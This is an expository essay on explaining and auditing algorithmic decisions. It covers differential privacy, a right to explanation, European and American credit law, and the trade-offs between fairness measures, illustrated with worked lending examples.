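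The lender could ask each borrower to toss a coin in private. On heads, the borrower tells the truth. On tails, the borrower tosses again and says "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. On average, half of the borrowers get heads first and answer truthfully, and another quarter give the true answer by chance, so each answer has a three in four chance of being true. Statisticians call this "randomised response".

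The lender can still learn what it wanted to know. If a share p of borrowers have used a moneylender, the expected share of "yes" answers is

¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p.

So if 350 out of 1,000 borrowers say "yes", the lender can estimate that p is 20%. The estimate is less precise than one from honest answers, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points instead of 1.3.

Differential privacy measures how much protection the borrowers get. A procedure M has this property, at a level written as ε, if for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and every set S of possible outputs,

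P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection, and if ε is 0, no single person's data affects the probabilities.

For the survey, let D and D′ be identical except that one borrower has used a moneylender in D and has not in D′. That borrower says "yes" with probability ¾ in D and ¼ in D′, a ratio of 3. For "no" the probabilities are the other way round, so the ratio is again 3 if D and D′ change places. The other borrowers toss their own coins, and the probabilities of their answers are the same in both datasets and cancel out. No complete list of answers can therefore be more than three times as likely under one dataset as under the other. The same limit applies to any set of such lists, because its probability is just the sum of theirs. So e^ε = 3, and

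ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

A borrower can interpret this as a change in the lender's suspicion. If the lender already thought there was a 10% chance that the borrower had used a moneylender, a "yes" would triple the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, raising the chance to 25%. The borrower could still plausibly attribute the answer to the coin.

Now suppose the lender feeds all the answers into a neural network that nobody can interpret. Any result the network could produce corresponds to some set of answers, and the limit already holds for every set of answers, so it also holds for the network's results, provided that the network uses no other information about the borrower's secret. The borrower, or someone the borrower trusts, only has to understand the coin tosses to rely on this guarantee. The borrower doesn't need to know anything about the network or trust the lender.

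### When an explanation becomes redundant

The survey makes it possible to say when an explanation adds nothing towards a goal. Borrowers could still have good reason to ask for one if the guarantee promised the wrong thing, if nobody had properly established it, if it did not apply to what the lender was really doing, or if they were entitled to reasons anyway. An explanation is therefore redundant if four conditions hold:

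1. The formal property captures the goal.
2. The check is sound.
3. The check covers the system in use and the conditions in which people use it.
4. Nobody has a claim to reasons on other grounds.

Differential privacy gives borrowers only part of the privacy they may want. It limits what the lender can learn from one person's participation, but not what the lender can learn about people in general. If the survey shows that moneylenders are common in a certain postcode, the lender may start refusing people who live there, including people who never took part. Differential privacy also does not specify how small ε should be.

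No proof can establish that a formal property captures a goal, because the goal is informal. As Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, people can only argue that a formal definition matches an intuitive idea. One good argument is that independent attempts at a definition turn out to be equivalent, as happened when mathematicians defined what it means for something to be computable. Another is that only one definition meets all the requirements any acceptable definition must satisfy. Bordt and colleagues use the same standard to criticize explanations. LIME, SHAP and similar methods are all meant to show which inputs were important, yet they often give very different answers. They therefore cannot all be measuring the same thing, and an explanation with no clear meaning does little to make up for what a formal property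 misses.

Whether a check is sound depends on the property being checked. Trial runs may estimate a model's accuracy well, but they are a poor way to establish differential privacy. If a procedure published everyone's true answers once in a million runs, a thousand trials would almost certainly miss it. This counts against Shen's claim that running a model at will is sufficient. The claim that it is necessary also looks doubtful here, because borrowers can rely on a proof about the coin tosses without running the lender's analysis.

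Most people cannot judge whether a check is sound. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) says that assessing a model's reliability takes statistical and computational expertise that the people it affects can't reasonably be expected to have. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that anyone who acts on a model's results still needs their own reasons to think it reliable, and that this usually requires institutions to divide the work. Drug regulators do this work for patients. Babic and colleagues add that people would not trust an approved drug if they believed the regulator had no interest in their safety.

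A sound check may also apply to something other than the system people are using. If the lender repeats its survey every month for a year and borrowers toss new coins each time, the limit on the ratio rises from 3 to 3¹², or 531,441, which is almost no protection. An app that tosses the coins for borrowers but stores their true answers offers no protection from the lender, even if the proof about the coins is correct. Certificates for neural networks are similarly limited. According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), "certified robustness" guarantees that a model's prediction will stay the same under small changes to an input, but not that the model will still work well as the world gradually changes.

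Finally, people may be owed reasons even if a system passes every check. Babic and colleagues think that people refused scarce or important things may have a right to a justification, partly because it acknowledges them as individuals. A certificate showing that the kidney queue is fair on average would not explain why Tom is 57th.

Collision-avoidance systems in aircraft probably come close to meeting all four conditions. The pneumonia networks did not, because predicting deaths under usual care is a different goal from deciding whom to send home. But even when a condition fails, an explanation may not help. The borrowers with the dishonest app need someone to inspect the app, and explaining how the lender's neural network uses their answers would not protect them.

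### Past reliability and new cases

The main objection to this approach is that a model's reliability on past cases may be weak evidence of its reliability on new ones. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that many models do extremely well in training and then fail in use, because the population has changed or they relied on a misleading pattern. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity a problem in medicine partly because it may keep people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original data. Grote compares post-hoc explanations, reliabilism and readable models as remedies and concludes that readable models are the most promising.

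*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a famous failure of this kind. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance software reused parts that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

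Durán replies that reliability means a tendency to give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, which people have to specify, so a good record is not enough. A face-recognition program may be reliable for uncovered faces but unreliable for people in surgical masks, so its users should stop relying on their earlier assessment when a pandemic begins. Durán says that formal verification, a mathematical check of a program against its requirements, would have caught the error in the Ariane 5 rocket's software. Engineers could read the code, but nobody had properly checked it against the new rocket's flight path, so its readability did not prevent the failure.

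This is a good reply when people know that conditions have changed, as everyone did with the masks. But a lender might not notice that its applicants had begun to change jobs more often, and it would learn only months later that more of them were defaulting. If it knew that its model relied heavily on years in the same job, it would know to watch for that change. People can therefore learn which conditions to monitor by reading a model, although they still have to retest it when those conditions change.

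In a related objection, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one very serious error can make people stop relying on a system, even if the error hardly affects the average. Durán's example is a forensic program that has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. Durán suggests running the program again under similar conditions, because an error that recurs is probably systematic rather than bad luck. This is sensible, but it helps only after someone has recognised the mistake.

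Reliability also gives limited guidance when a doctor and a model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making (2025)* argues that computational reliabilism can settle such disagreements only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable than the other, which is rare and hard to establish. Even then, always deferring to the more reliable one loses some correct diagnoses. Suppose a model makes the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 90 of 100 patients, a doctor does so for 85, and they disagree about 15. The model must be right about 10 of those and the doctor about 5. If the doctor always defers, those 5 patients get the wrong diagnosis. An explanation that helped the doctor recognise some of them would be valuable, even though the 90% figure is correct.

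## The case that people are owed an explanation in any event

Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants has a correct certificate that its model makes errors at the same rate in both groups. In each group, the model refuses 10% of the people who would have repaid and approves 10% of those who would not. In group B, 400 people would have repaid, so the model wrongly refuses 40 of them. One of the 40 earns £31,000 a year, but a clerk typed £13,000 into her file and the model refused her because of that mistake.

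She cannot learn this from the certificate, which would be equally true if the lender had refused a different 40 people who would have repaid. If the lender corrected her file and approved her, the error rate for good borrowers in group B would fall from 10% to 9.75%, a change that an auditor working from a sample would almost certainly miss. The lender refused 580 people in group B, and about 7% of those refusals were mistakes, but she cannot know whether hers was one. Even if the clerk had typed her income correctly, she could not learn from the certificate what to change before applying again.

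### Why people need to know the rules

In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officers arrest Josef K. without telling him the charge, and he is executed a year later. He never learns the rules, so he cannot follow them or show that he did. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that opaque institutions put real people in a similar position. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify low-performing teachers. It was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why.

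Vredenburgh says that these teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to influence the rules, plan one's life to meet them, and challenge mistakes or unfairness afterwards. Planning depends on being able to challenge mistakes, because it makes little sense to spend years building a good credit record if a typing error can ruin it and nobody will correct the error.

On Vredenburgh's theory of rights, this interest supports a right to explanation only if three conditions hold. The interest must be important, widely shared and under threat. Explanations must protect it better than the alternatives. And they must not be so burdensome that someone could reasonably reject the arrangement.

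People's interest in an explanation is important when an institution has power over them that they cannot realistically avoid. Courts and welfare offices are clear examples. Lenders may be another, at least where people without savings need credit to get an education. The argument also applies to bureaucracies run entirely by people, which could violate the same right.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that explanations are necessary. Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known how to use it. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score needs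 to know why the employer used the score before she can dispute that reason. She may not know that the employer was using it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure of that.

Behm's case could also be an argument for free legal advice. Vredenburgh thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates as well as explanations. When Indiana tried out an automated system for deciding who could receive welfare, people got notices reading "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to find out which document or signature was missing.

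### What kind of explanation

Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people two kinds of explanation. One states the rule and the main reasons for it, such as "We refuse people who spend over 40% of their income on debt, because they default much more often". The other states the rule and what generally helps people meet its purpose, such as "People who clear their card balance every month are less likely to fall behind". (Both examples are invented.) Neither describes how a model processed one applicant's file. Vredenburgh limits the burden of explanation this way, because a lender could keep a complicated model and explain it with simpler, roughly accurate rules.

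A loan applicant might learn from a counterfactual explanation that she could get a different decision from the model by asking for a higher credit limit, even though this wouldn't help her repay. Information about what helps borrowers repay would serve her and the lender better, though she would also need to know that acting on it would make the model more likely to approve her.

Knowing a system's general rules can be enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of seasonal work and nothing in the other six, the program would assume that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work and properly claimed benefits. After campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong without needing an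 explanation of their own cases.

This would not have helped the woman with the mistyped income. The lender's rule may be sensible, and she may know it, but it still gives the wrong answer if the lender applies it to £13,000. She needs to see her own data as well as the rule.

### Contesting a refusal

She could get that error corrected without an explanation of the model if the lender sent her a copy of her file. A counterfactual explanation might help her less, since it could include her late payments but not her income.

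Other mistakes are harder to challenge without knowing the system's reasons. Suppose her file correctly shows two missed payments, but she missed them because her bank's computers failed. She would have no reason to mention the bank unless she knew that the payments had counted against her. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that people can often challenge faulty or missing data if they know what data the system used, but to challenge its reasoning they have to know what the reasoning was.

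Some philosophers, including Buijsman in earlier work, have proposed that institutions publish a system's goals, accuracy, biases and complaint procedures instead of explaining its inner workings. Buijsman now thinks this is useful but incomplete. Publishing this information lets people object to the system as a whole, but even a good system can make a bad decision about one person.

Buijsman also offers an argument for people who care only about results. Appeals correct individual errors and show developers what to fix. A system's accuracy when a lender starts using it doesn't include these later improvements, so a slightly less accurate system might do better in the long run if people can challenge it effectively. This is plausible, but Buijsman gives no figures for how much appeals improve results. He also accepts that this argument doesn't count against an opaque system that still produces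 better results despite all these problems.

Buijsman cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks that people who use AI to exercise power over others need democratic legitimacy, and that this legitimacy requires explanations even if the system serves the common good. On this view, the applicant would have a claim to reasons even if no appeal could change her result. Vredenburgh's more practical argument supports this claim less, since she regards an explanation of a benefits decision as useless for overturning it if there is no appeals process.

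### Whether the right exists at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases there is no such right. They think the most plausible versions of it are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a worse way of getting what people want. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right.

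The mistyped income supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because a right to see one's own file would be enough to correct it. The bank failure supports Vredenburgh. Cases like the bank failure are hard to count, partly because people who never learn why they were refused cannot report that the reasons were bad. Rarity may also matter less than Karlan and Kugelberg suggest. Even if most people who appeal against a court's decision lose, that is not a good reason to abolish appeals. Rarity would be a better argument against a right to an explanation if explanations were very expensive.

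Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, also treat explanations as something to weigh against their cost. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. They find that society generally expects an explanation when three things are true:

- the decision affected someone other than the person who made it
- it would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake
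- there is some reason to think that a mistake occurred

A refused loan easily meets the first two conditions. The third is harder for the woman with the mistyped income to meet, because she has no particular reason to suspect a mistake until she sees her file. Doshi-Velez and Kortz treat the conditions as flexible, and say that weaker evidence may justify an explanation when an injury is serious and easy to put right.

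They also point out that people can sometimes get a remedy without an explanation. Under American product liability law, someone injured by a badly designed product can receive compensation without finding out how the manufacturer chose the design. A similar rule could require lenders to compensate people they wrongfully refuse. But someone would first have to show that the refusal was wrongful, and a wrongful refusal is much harder to see than an injury.

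### The double-standard objection

People make many important decisions without fully explaining how they reached them. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that it is therefore unfair to demand much more from algorithms. Loan officers rely on hunches and may prefer a well-dressed applicant to an unshaven one without realising it. Judges give reasons, but some decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Research also suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors.

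Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. We could explain why Mary stayed at home on Saturday by describing the physics of her body, how her brain works, or her wish to save money for a house. Only the last explanation would help her friends. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithms should usually be like this last kind, giving the factors that counted and how much each mattered. They criticise a UK House of Lords committee for opposing, in 2018, the use of AI for decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". They fear that such rules would keep powerful systems out of the areas where those systems could do most good.

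The objection from Zerilli and colleagues does not count against the refused applicant's claim to an explanation, because they say explicitly that there should be a right to explanation and dispute only its form. In one example they approve of, a driver is told that she would have got the cheapest insurance if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. A refused borrower would probably be happy with a similar explanation.

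The reasons people give for their decisions may still be too low a standard for explanations. If a loan officer blames late payments but really disliked the applicant's accent, the applicant will spend a year paying on time and may be refused again. The same would happen if the lender's software listed late payments as the reason when the model had relied on her postcode. Zerilli and colleagues show that people often tolerate this kind of error from one another, but that does not mean they should accept it from a lender who can avoid it.

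Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for a related reason. They argue that engineers have more responsibility for what an algorithm does because its design is much easier to inspect and change than a brain. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. It would be true but unhelpful to say that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply. Investigators had to know that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down. The example shows that investigators sometimes need technical details, but it does not show that someone refused a loan needs them too.

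Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Human thinking is opaque in much the same way from one person to the next, and people have had a long time to learn what to expect from it. AI systems differ widely and change quickly, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody thinks to look for. This seems a good reason for caution with unfamiliar systems, but it is less convincing for a simple credit model that a lender has used for 20 years. It also supports more testing as much as more explanation.

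### Explaining the decision or the decision-maker

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that it is a mistake to require AI to be explainable, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision. His daughter owes an explanation if she hits her brother, but not if she suddenly starts dancing. We don't require all children to be explainable just because some of the things they do need explaining. Similarly, a bank can use an opaque model to flag a suspicious card payment, because the customer then confirms whether it was genuine.

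Robbins argues that lenders should not use opaque machine learning to refuse loans, because a refusal can seriously harm the applicant and so needs an explanation. A model's good track record is not a sufficient reason for a refusal. Similarly, saying that a surgeon is the best in the world does not explain why she left a sponge inside a patient.

Robbins disagrees with Vredenburgh about who most needs the explanation. An applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income may not know whether they really were. A loan officer would know, and could overrule the model. Robbins therefore thinks the explanation should go mainly to the person using the system, though he accepts that applicants may need one for other purposes, such as challenging a refusal. In the bank-failure example, however, the applicant knows something the loan officer does not, so each of them can catch mistakes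 the other would miss.

Robbins also sees a problem with requiring explanations for machine learning decisions. People can judge the reasons given only if they already know which reasons are acceptable, and if they know that, they could write the rules themselves and would not need machine learning. This argument goes too far, because a lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable reasons without knowing how much weight to give each, and a model can learn the weights from past loans. People can also spot bad reasons that nobody had listed, such as the red sports car.

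Buijsman accepts that the decision is what needs explaining, but argues that opaque models can still have a role. A health insurer described in his paper lets an AI system approve claims that score well. Employees examine the rest without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every rejection. The lender could do the same. Its model approves 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants, so loan officers would review the other 1,000 files. This would be slow, and the officers might judge the files less accurately than the model. They would also give the kind of human reasons that Zerilli and colleagues distrust. But an applicant could talk to the person who refused her, tell them about the bank failure and ask them to reconsider.

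### European law

Lawyers long disagreed about whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in a recital, which is not binding, but its binding text gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

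On 27 February 2025 the EU's highest court decided what "meaningful information" means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had used an automated assessment to rate the customer as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the GDPR by not providing this information, or at least not properly explaining why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the EU court what the firm had to disclose.

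According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggests it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

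Because of the words "actually applied", a lender could not comply by inventing a respectable justification for a refusal it had made on other grounds. But the ruling requires less than Vredenburgh does, since a firm can describe its procedure without defending it.

Firms often say that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a firm must give the information it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. Firms therefore cannot judge their own claims to secrecy, but the customer may not see everything. A country's law also cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

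Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that denies people loans as an example of a high-risk use. The right can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision after seeing a score. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

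Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has since moved the Act's compliance deadline for Annex III systems from August 2026 to December 2027. This does not necessarily delay Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the duties on those who build and use high-risk systems. If the delay covers only those duties, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, so if the delay also covers the rules for classifying systems, a lender could argue that no system is subject to it yet. A borrower refused by an automated system can rely more safely on the GDPR.

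### American credit notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before the current debate about AI. Vredenburgh contrasts this with American discrimination law, under which employers generally have to justify a hiring practice only after someone finds evidence of unfairness, such as a large gap in hiring rates between groups. A refused borrower is entitled to reasons without any such evidence. Vredenburgh defends the difference by arguing that one credit decision usually matters more than one employer's decision about a job application.

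Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has traditionally required lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the required score has not been enough. But the official commentary has let lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so a lender could write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

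A notice that gave "income" as the reason might lead the woman who earns £31,000 to check her file and find the mistake. It would help someone whose file was correct much less, because it would not state how much more they had to earn.

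## Whether fairness can be fully specified

A lender could give every refused applicant a true and specific reason and still turn down one ethnic group far more often than another. Suppose it approves all applicants who live in the north and refuses everyone else. Anyone can understand this rule, it uses no protected attribute, and a refusal notice could state it in full. But if 80% of applicants in group A live in the north and only 30% of those in group B do, the two groups' approval rates will differ by 50 percentage points.

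Trying to make a rule fair only by leaving out the protected attribute is known as "fairness through unawareness", which *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls too permissive. Nobody can work out the 50-point gap from the rule alone, because it depends on where people live. A reader who knows the area might suspect a problem, but would have to count approvals, or a sample of them, to learn whether the gap was 5 points or 50.

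Bordt and colleagues say the same of the additive models that Caruana uses. A doctor can see how such a model's prediction changes with each input, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use. If a statistic already measures that, they would rather people use it than infer the answer from explanations. They accept that explanations may help someone find out why a model is unfair, and for the postcode rule the reason is obvious.

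Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, but reading the lender's rule does not. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, point out that Regulation B generally bars American creditors from collecting demographic information about applicants. A lender might therefore be able to publish its rule but not measure the gap between groups.

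### Four ways to measure fairness

The gap in approval rates captures only one idea of fairness. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 technical definitions, but most of the argument concerns four of them.

Demographic parity is the condition that the lender approves both groups at the same rate:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives a formal version that allows a small difference. American employment regulators have long used a related rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Under the postcode rule, group B's rate is 37.5% of group A's.

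Dwork and colleagues think parity in approval rates is not enough, because a lender can satisfy it in bad faith. It could approve 500 good borrowers from group A and 500 people from group B who were bound to default, then cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to group B.

Equal error rates are a different condition, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It compares only people who would turn out the same way:

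P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would not repay, A) = P(approved | would not repay, B).

Researchers call the two lines together "equalized odds" and the first line alone "equal opportunity". *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) motivates these criteria by noting that demographic parity rules out even perfect decisions if the groups repay at different rates. If a lender approved exactly the 600 people in A and the 400 in B who would repay, it would miss demographic parity by 20 points, but its error rates would be zero in both groups.

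Equal precision means that an approval is equally good evidence of repayment whichever group the borrower belongs to:

P(would repay | approved, A) = P(would repay | approved, B).

Chouldechova calls this "predictive parity" in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Calibration is a related condition for scores. In its strict form, if a model gives people a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of those in each group should repay.

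These three conditions compare averages, so they promise nothing to any one applicant. Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness to fill that gap. Someone first decides how different any two applicants are for the purposes of the loan, and expresses this as a distance d between 0 and 1. The lender must then ensure that for every pair of applicants x and y,

|P(x is approved) − P(y is approved)| ≤ d(x, y).

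If two people are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Under the postcode rule, two neighbours with identical finances who live on opposite sides of the boundary have chances of 100% and 0%. That would satisfy the condition only if the distance d between them were the maximum possible. Differential privacy is a special case of this idea, in which the similar things are two datasets that differ in one person's data.

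The hard part is choosing the distance d. A lender would have to decide, for example, whether someone who earns £30,000 and has never missed a payment is similar to someone who earns £45,000 and has missed two. To decide this for every pair of applicants, the lender would already need to have settled most of what fair lending means. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that people who count as similar in one context may not in another. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Even with an agreed distance, checking a sample of people cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair, according to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018).

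### Why the measures conflict

Of the 1,000 applicants in each group, 600 in A and 400 in B would repay. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. In A it approves 480 good borrowers and 80 bad ones, or 560 people. In B it approves 320 good borrowers and 120 bad ones, or 440. The groups have equal error rates but different approval rates and different precision. Of the approved borrowers, 85.7% in A would repay, compared with 72.7% in B.

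The lender could match the groups in other ways. In the table below, group A's results stay fixed and the lender always approves 80% of the good borrowers in group B. Only the number of bad borrowers it approves in B changes.

| | Would repay, approved | Would not repay, approved | All approvals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 480 of 600 (80%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 560 | 85.7% |
| Group B, equal error rates | 320 of 400 (80%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 440 | 72.7% |
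| Group B, equal precision | 320 of 400 (80%) | about 53 of 600 (9%) | about 373 | 85.7% |
| Group B, equal approval rates | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 560 | 57.1% |

Equal precision here requires a model that spots bad risks better in group B than in group A. If the lender cannot build one, it may have to raise the cut-off for group B and so also refuse more of that group's good borrowers.

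The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the lender approves, and f the share of the non-repayers whom it approves. Then p × t of the whole group get loans and repay them, while (1 − p) × f get loans and default. Dividing one by the other gives

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × t / f.

For group A this is 600/400 × 80/20 = 6, or six good borrowers for every bad one. For group B it is 400/600 × 80/20, or about 2.7. If the error rates are equal, t/f is the same in both groups, so precision can be equal only if p is the same too. The exceptions are extreme cases. A lender that never approved anyone who would default would have a precision of 100% in both groups, and one that approved only defaulters would have a precision of zero in both.

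Chouldechova derived an equivalent equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, the re-arrest score. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Both findings were correct, but they used different measures. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those figures, and with "rated high risk" in place of "approved", the equation shows that precision can be equal only if t/f is about 1.6 times as large for white defendants as for black defendants.

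Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for repayers in both groups, and the same average score for non-repayers in both groups. Let y be the average score of the repayers and x that of the non-repayers. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to the share of its members who repay, so

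group A: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6

group B: 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4.

The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0. The lender would have to predict perfectly, giving every repayer a score of 100% and every non-repayer a score of 0%. If the two groups repaid at the same rate, the equations would be identical and the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two exceptions. Meeting the conditions approximately also requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal repayment rates.

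The results do not rule out fair prediction. A lender can satisfy any one of the group measures and, as the table shows, can sometimes combine equal opportunity with another. It can also reduce the conflict by predicting better. If the model approved 95% of the repayers and 5% of the non-repayers in each group, precision would be 96.6% in A and 92.7% in B, a gap of 4 points instead of 13. The results also do not show that the groups must always repay at different rates. The difference may come from the effects of past discrimination, which a society could reduce, or partly from biased records. For example, COMPAS predicts re-arrest, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour.

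Making the model readable does not help, because the theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. Somebody still has to choose which fairness criterion to meet. A good borrower in group B might want equal error rates, so that she is as likely to get a loan as a good borrower in group A. The lender's investors might care most about precision. A campaigner who blames past discrimination for group B's lower repayment rate might prefer equal approval rates, although this could leave more people in group B with debts they cannot repay.

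The choice also depends on what happens to people after a mistake. When an employer screens CVs, a wrong rejection ends a candidate's chances, while a wrong acceptance leads only to an extra interview. In a criminal court, wrongly rating someone as high risk may keep that person in jail. Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The equation shows the trade-offs in each choice, and an explanation of the model may show how it produced its scores, but neither shows how many unpaid loans are worth accepting to avoid refusing one good borrower.

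Asking the public does not easily settle the question either. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people without technical training had trouble understanding fairness measures and did not agree with all of them. In some cases, people with a better understanding of demographic parity liked it less.

### How a simpler model can be less fair

The postcode rule shows that a readable rule can be unfair. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, go further and argue that simplifying a model can itself cause unfairness. Their theorems rest on four main assumptions:

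- Two applicants with the same complete file are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to.
- Group B is disadvantaged in the sense that the better the file, the higher the ratio of A applicants to B applicants who have it.
- No two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average chance of repaying by coincidence.
- The lender simplifies by sorting people into boxes according to some features, ignoring the rest, and giving everyone in a box the box's average score. Short decision trees work like this.

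In an invented example, a lender has 600 applicants with high incomes, 400 from group A and 200 from group B. Of these, 300 in A and 100 in B have clean payment records. People with clean records have a 90% chance of repaying and the others a 50% chance. To keep its model simple, the lender ignores payment records and gives all 600 the same score, their average chance of repaying, which is 77%.

Applicants in group B with clean records now have no way to show that they are more likely to repay. The lender also now has a reason to discriminate. The average chance of repaying is 80% among the 400 people from A and 70% among the 200 from B, so a lender that cared only about repayment would predict better if it rated group B lower. If it had kept the payment records, knowing an applicant's group would not have improved its predictions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens with any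 simplification that ignores group membership and mixes people with different chances of repaying.

They see a real parallel in American "ban-the-box" policies, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. In a large field experiment, Agan and Starr found that racial disparities in callbacks rose after the policies took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the records relied more on race.

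In their other theorem, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simplification of the kind they describe, there is a more complicated rule that does better on both repayment and lending to group B for some number of loans, and no worse on either for any other number. Suppose the lender can make only 300 loans. If it picks at random from the 600, it can expect 230 borrowers to repay and 100 loans to go to group B. If it first approves the 100 people in B with clean records and then picks the other 200 borrowers at random from those who remain, it can expect 238 to repay and 140 loans to go to group B.

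This is less damaging to readable models than it sounds. The better rule in the example ranks people from group B above people from group A with identical files, which is illegal for a lender if group membership is a protected attribute. (Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow it partly because some disadvantaged groups, such as people from poor regions, may not be legally protected.) If the lender used payment records and ignored group membership, it would choose its 300 borrowers from the 400 people with clean records, and about 270 would repay. Restoring this missing information would make the lender more accurate and remove its motive to discriminate, but only 75 of the loans would go to group B, fewer than under the simple rule.

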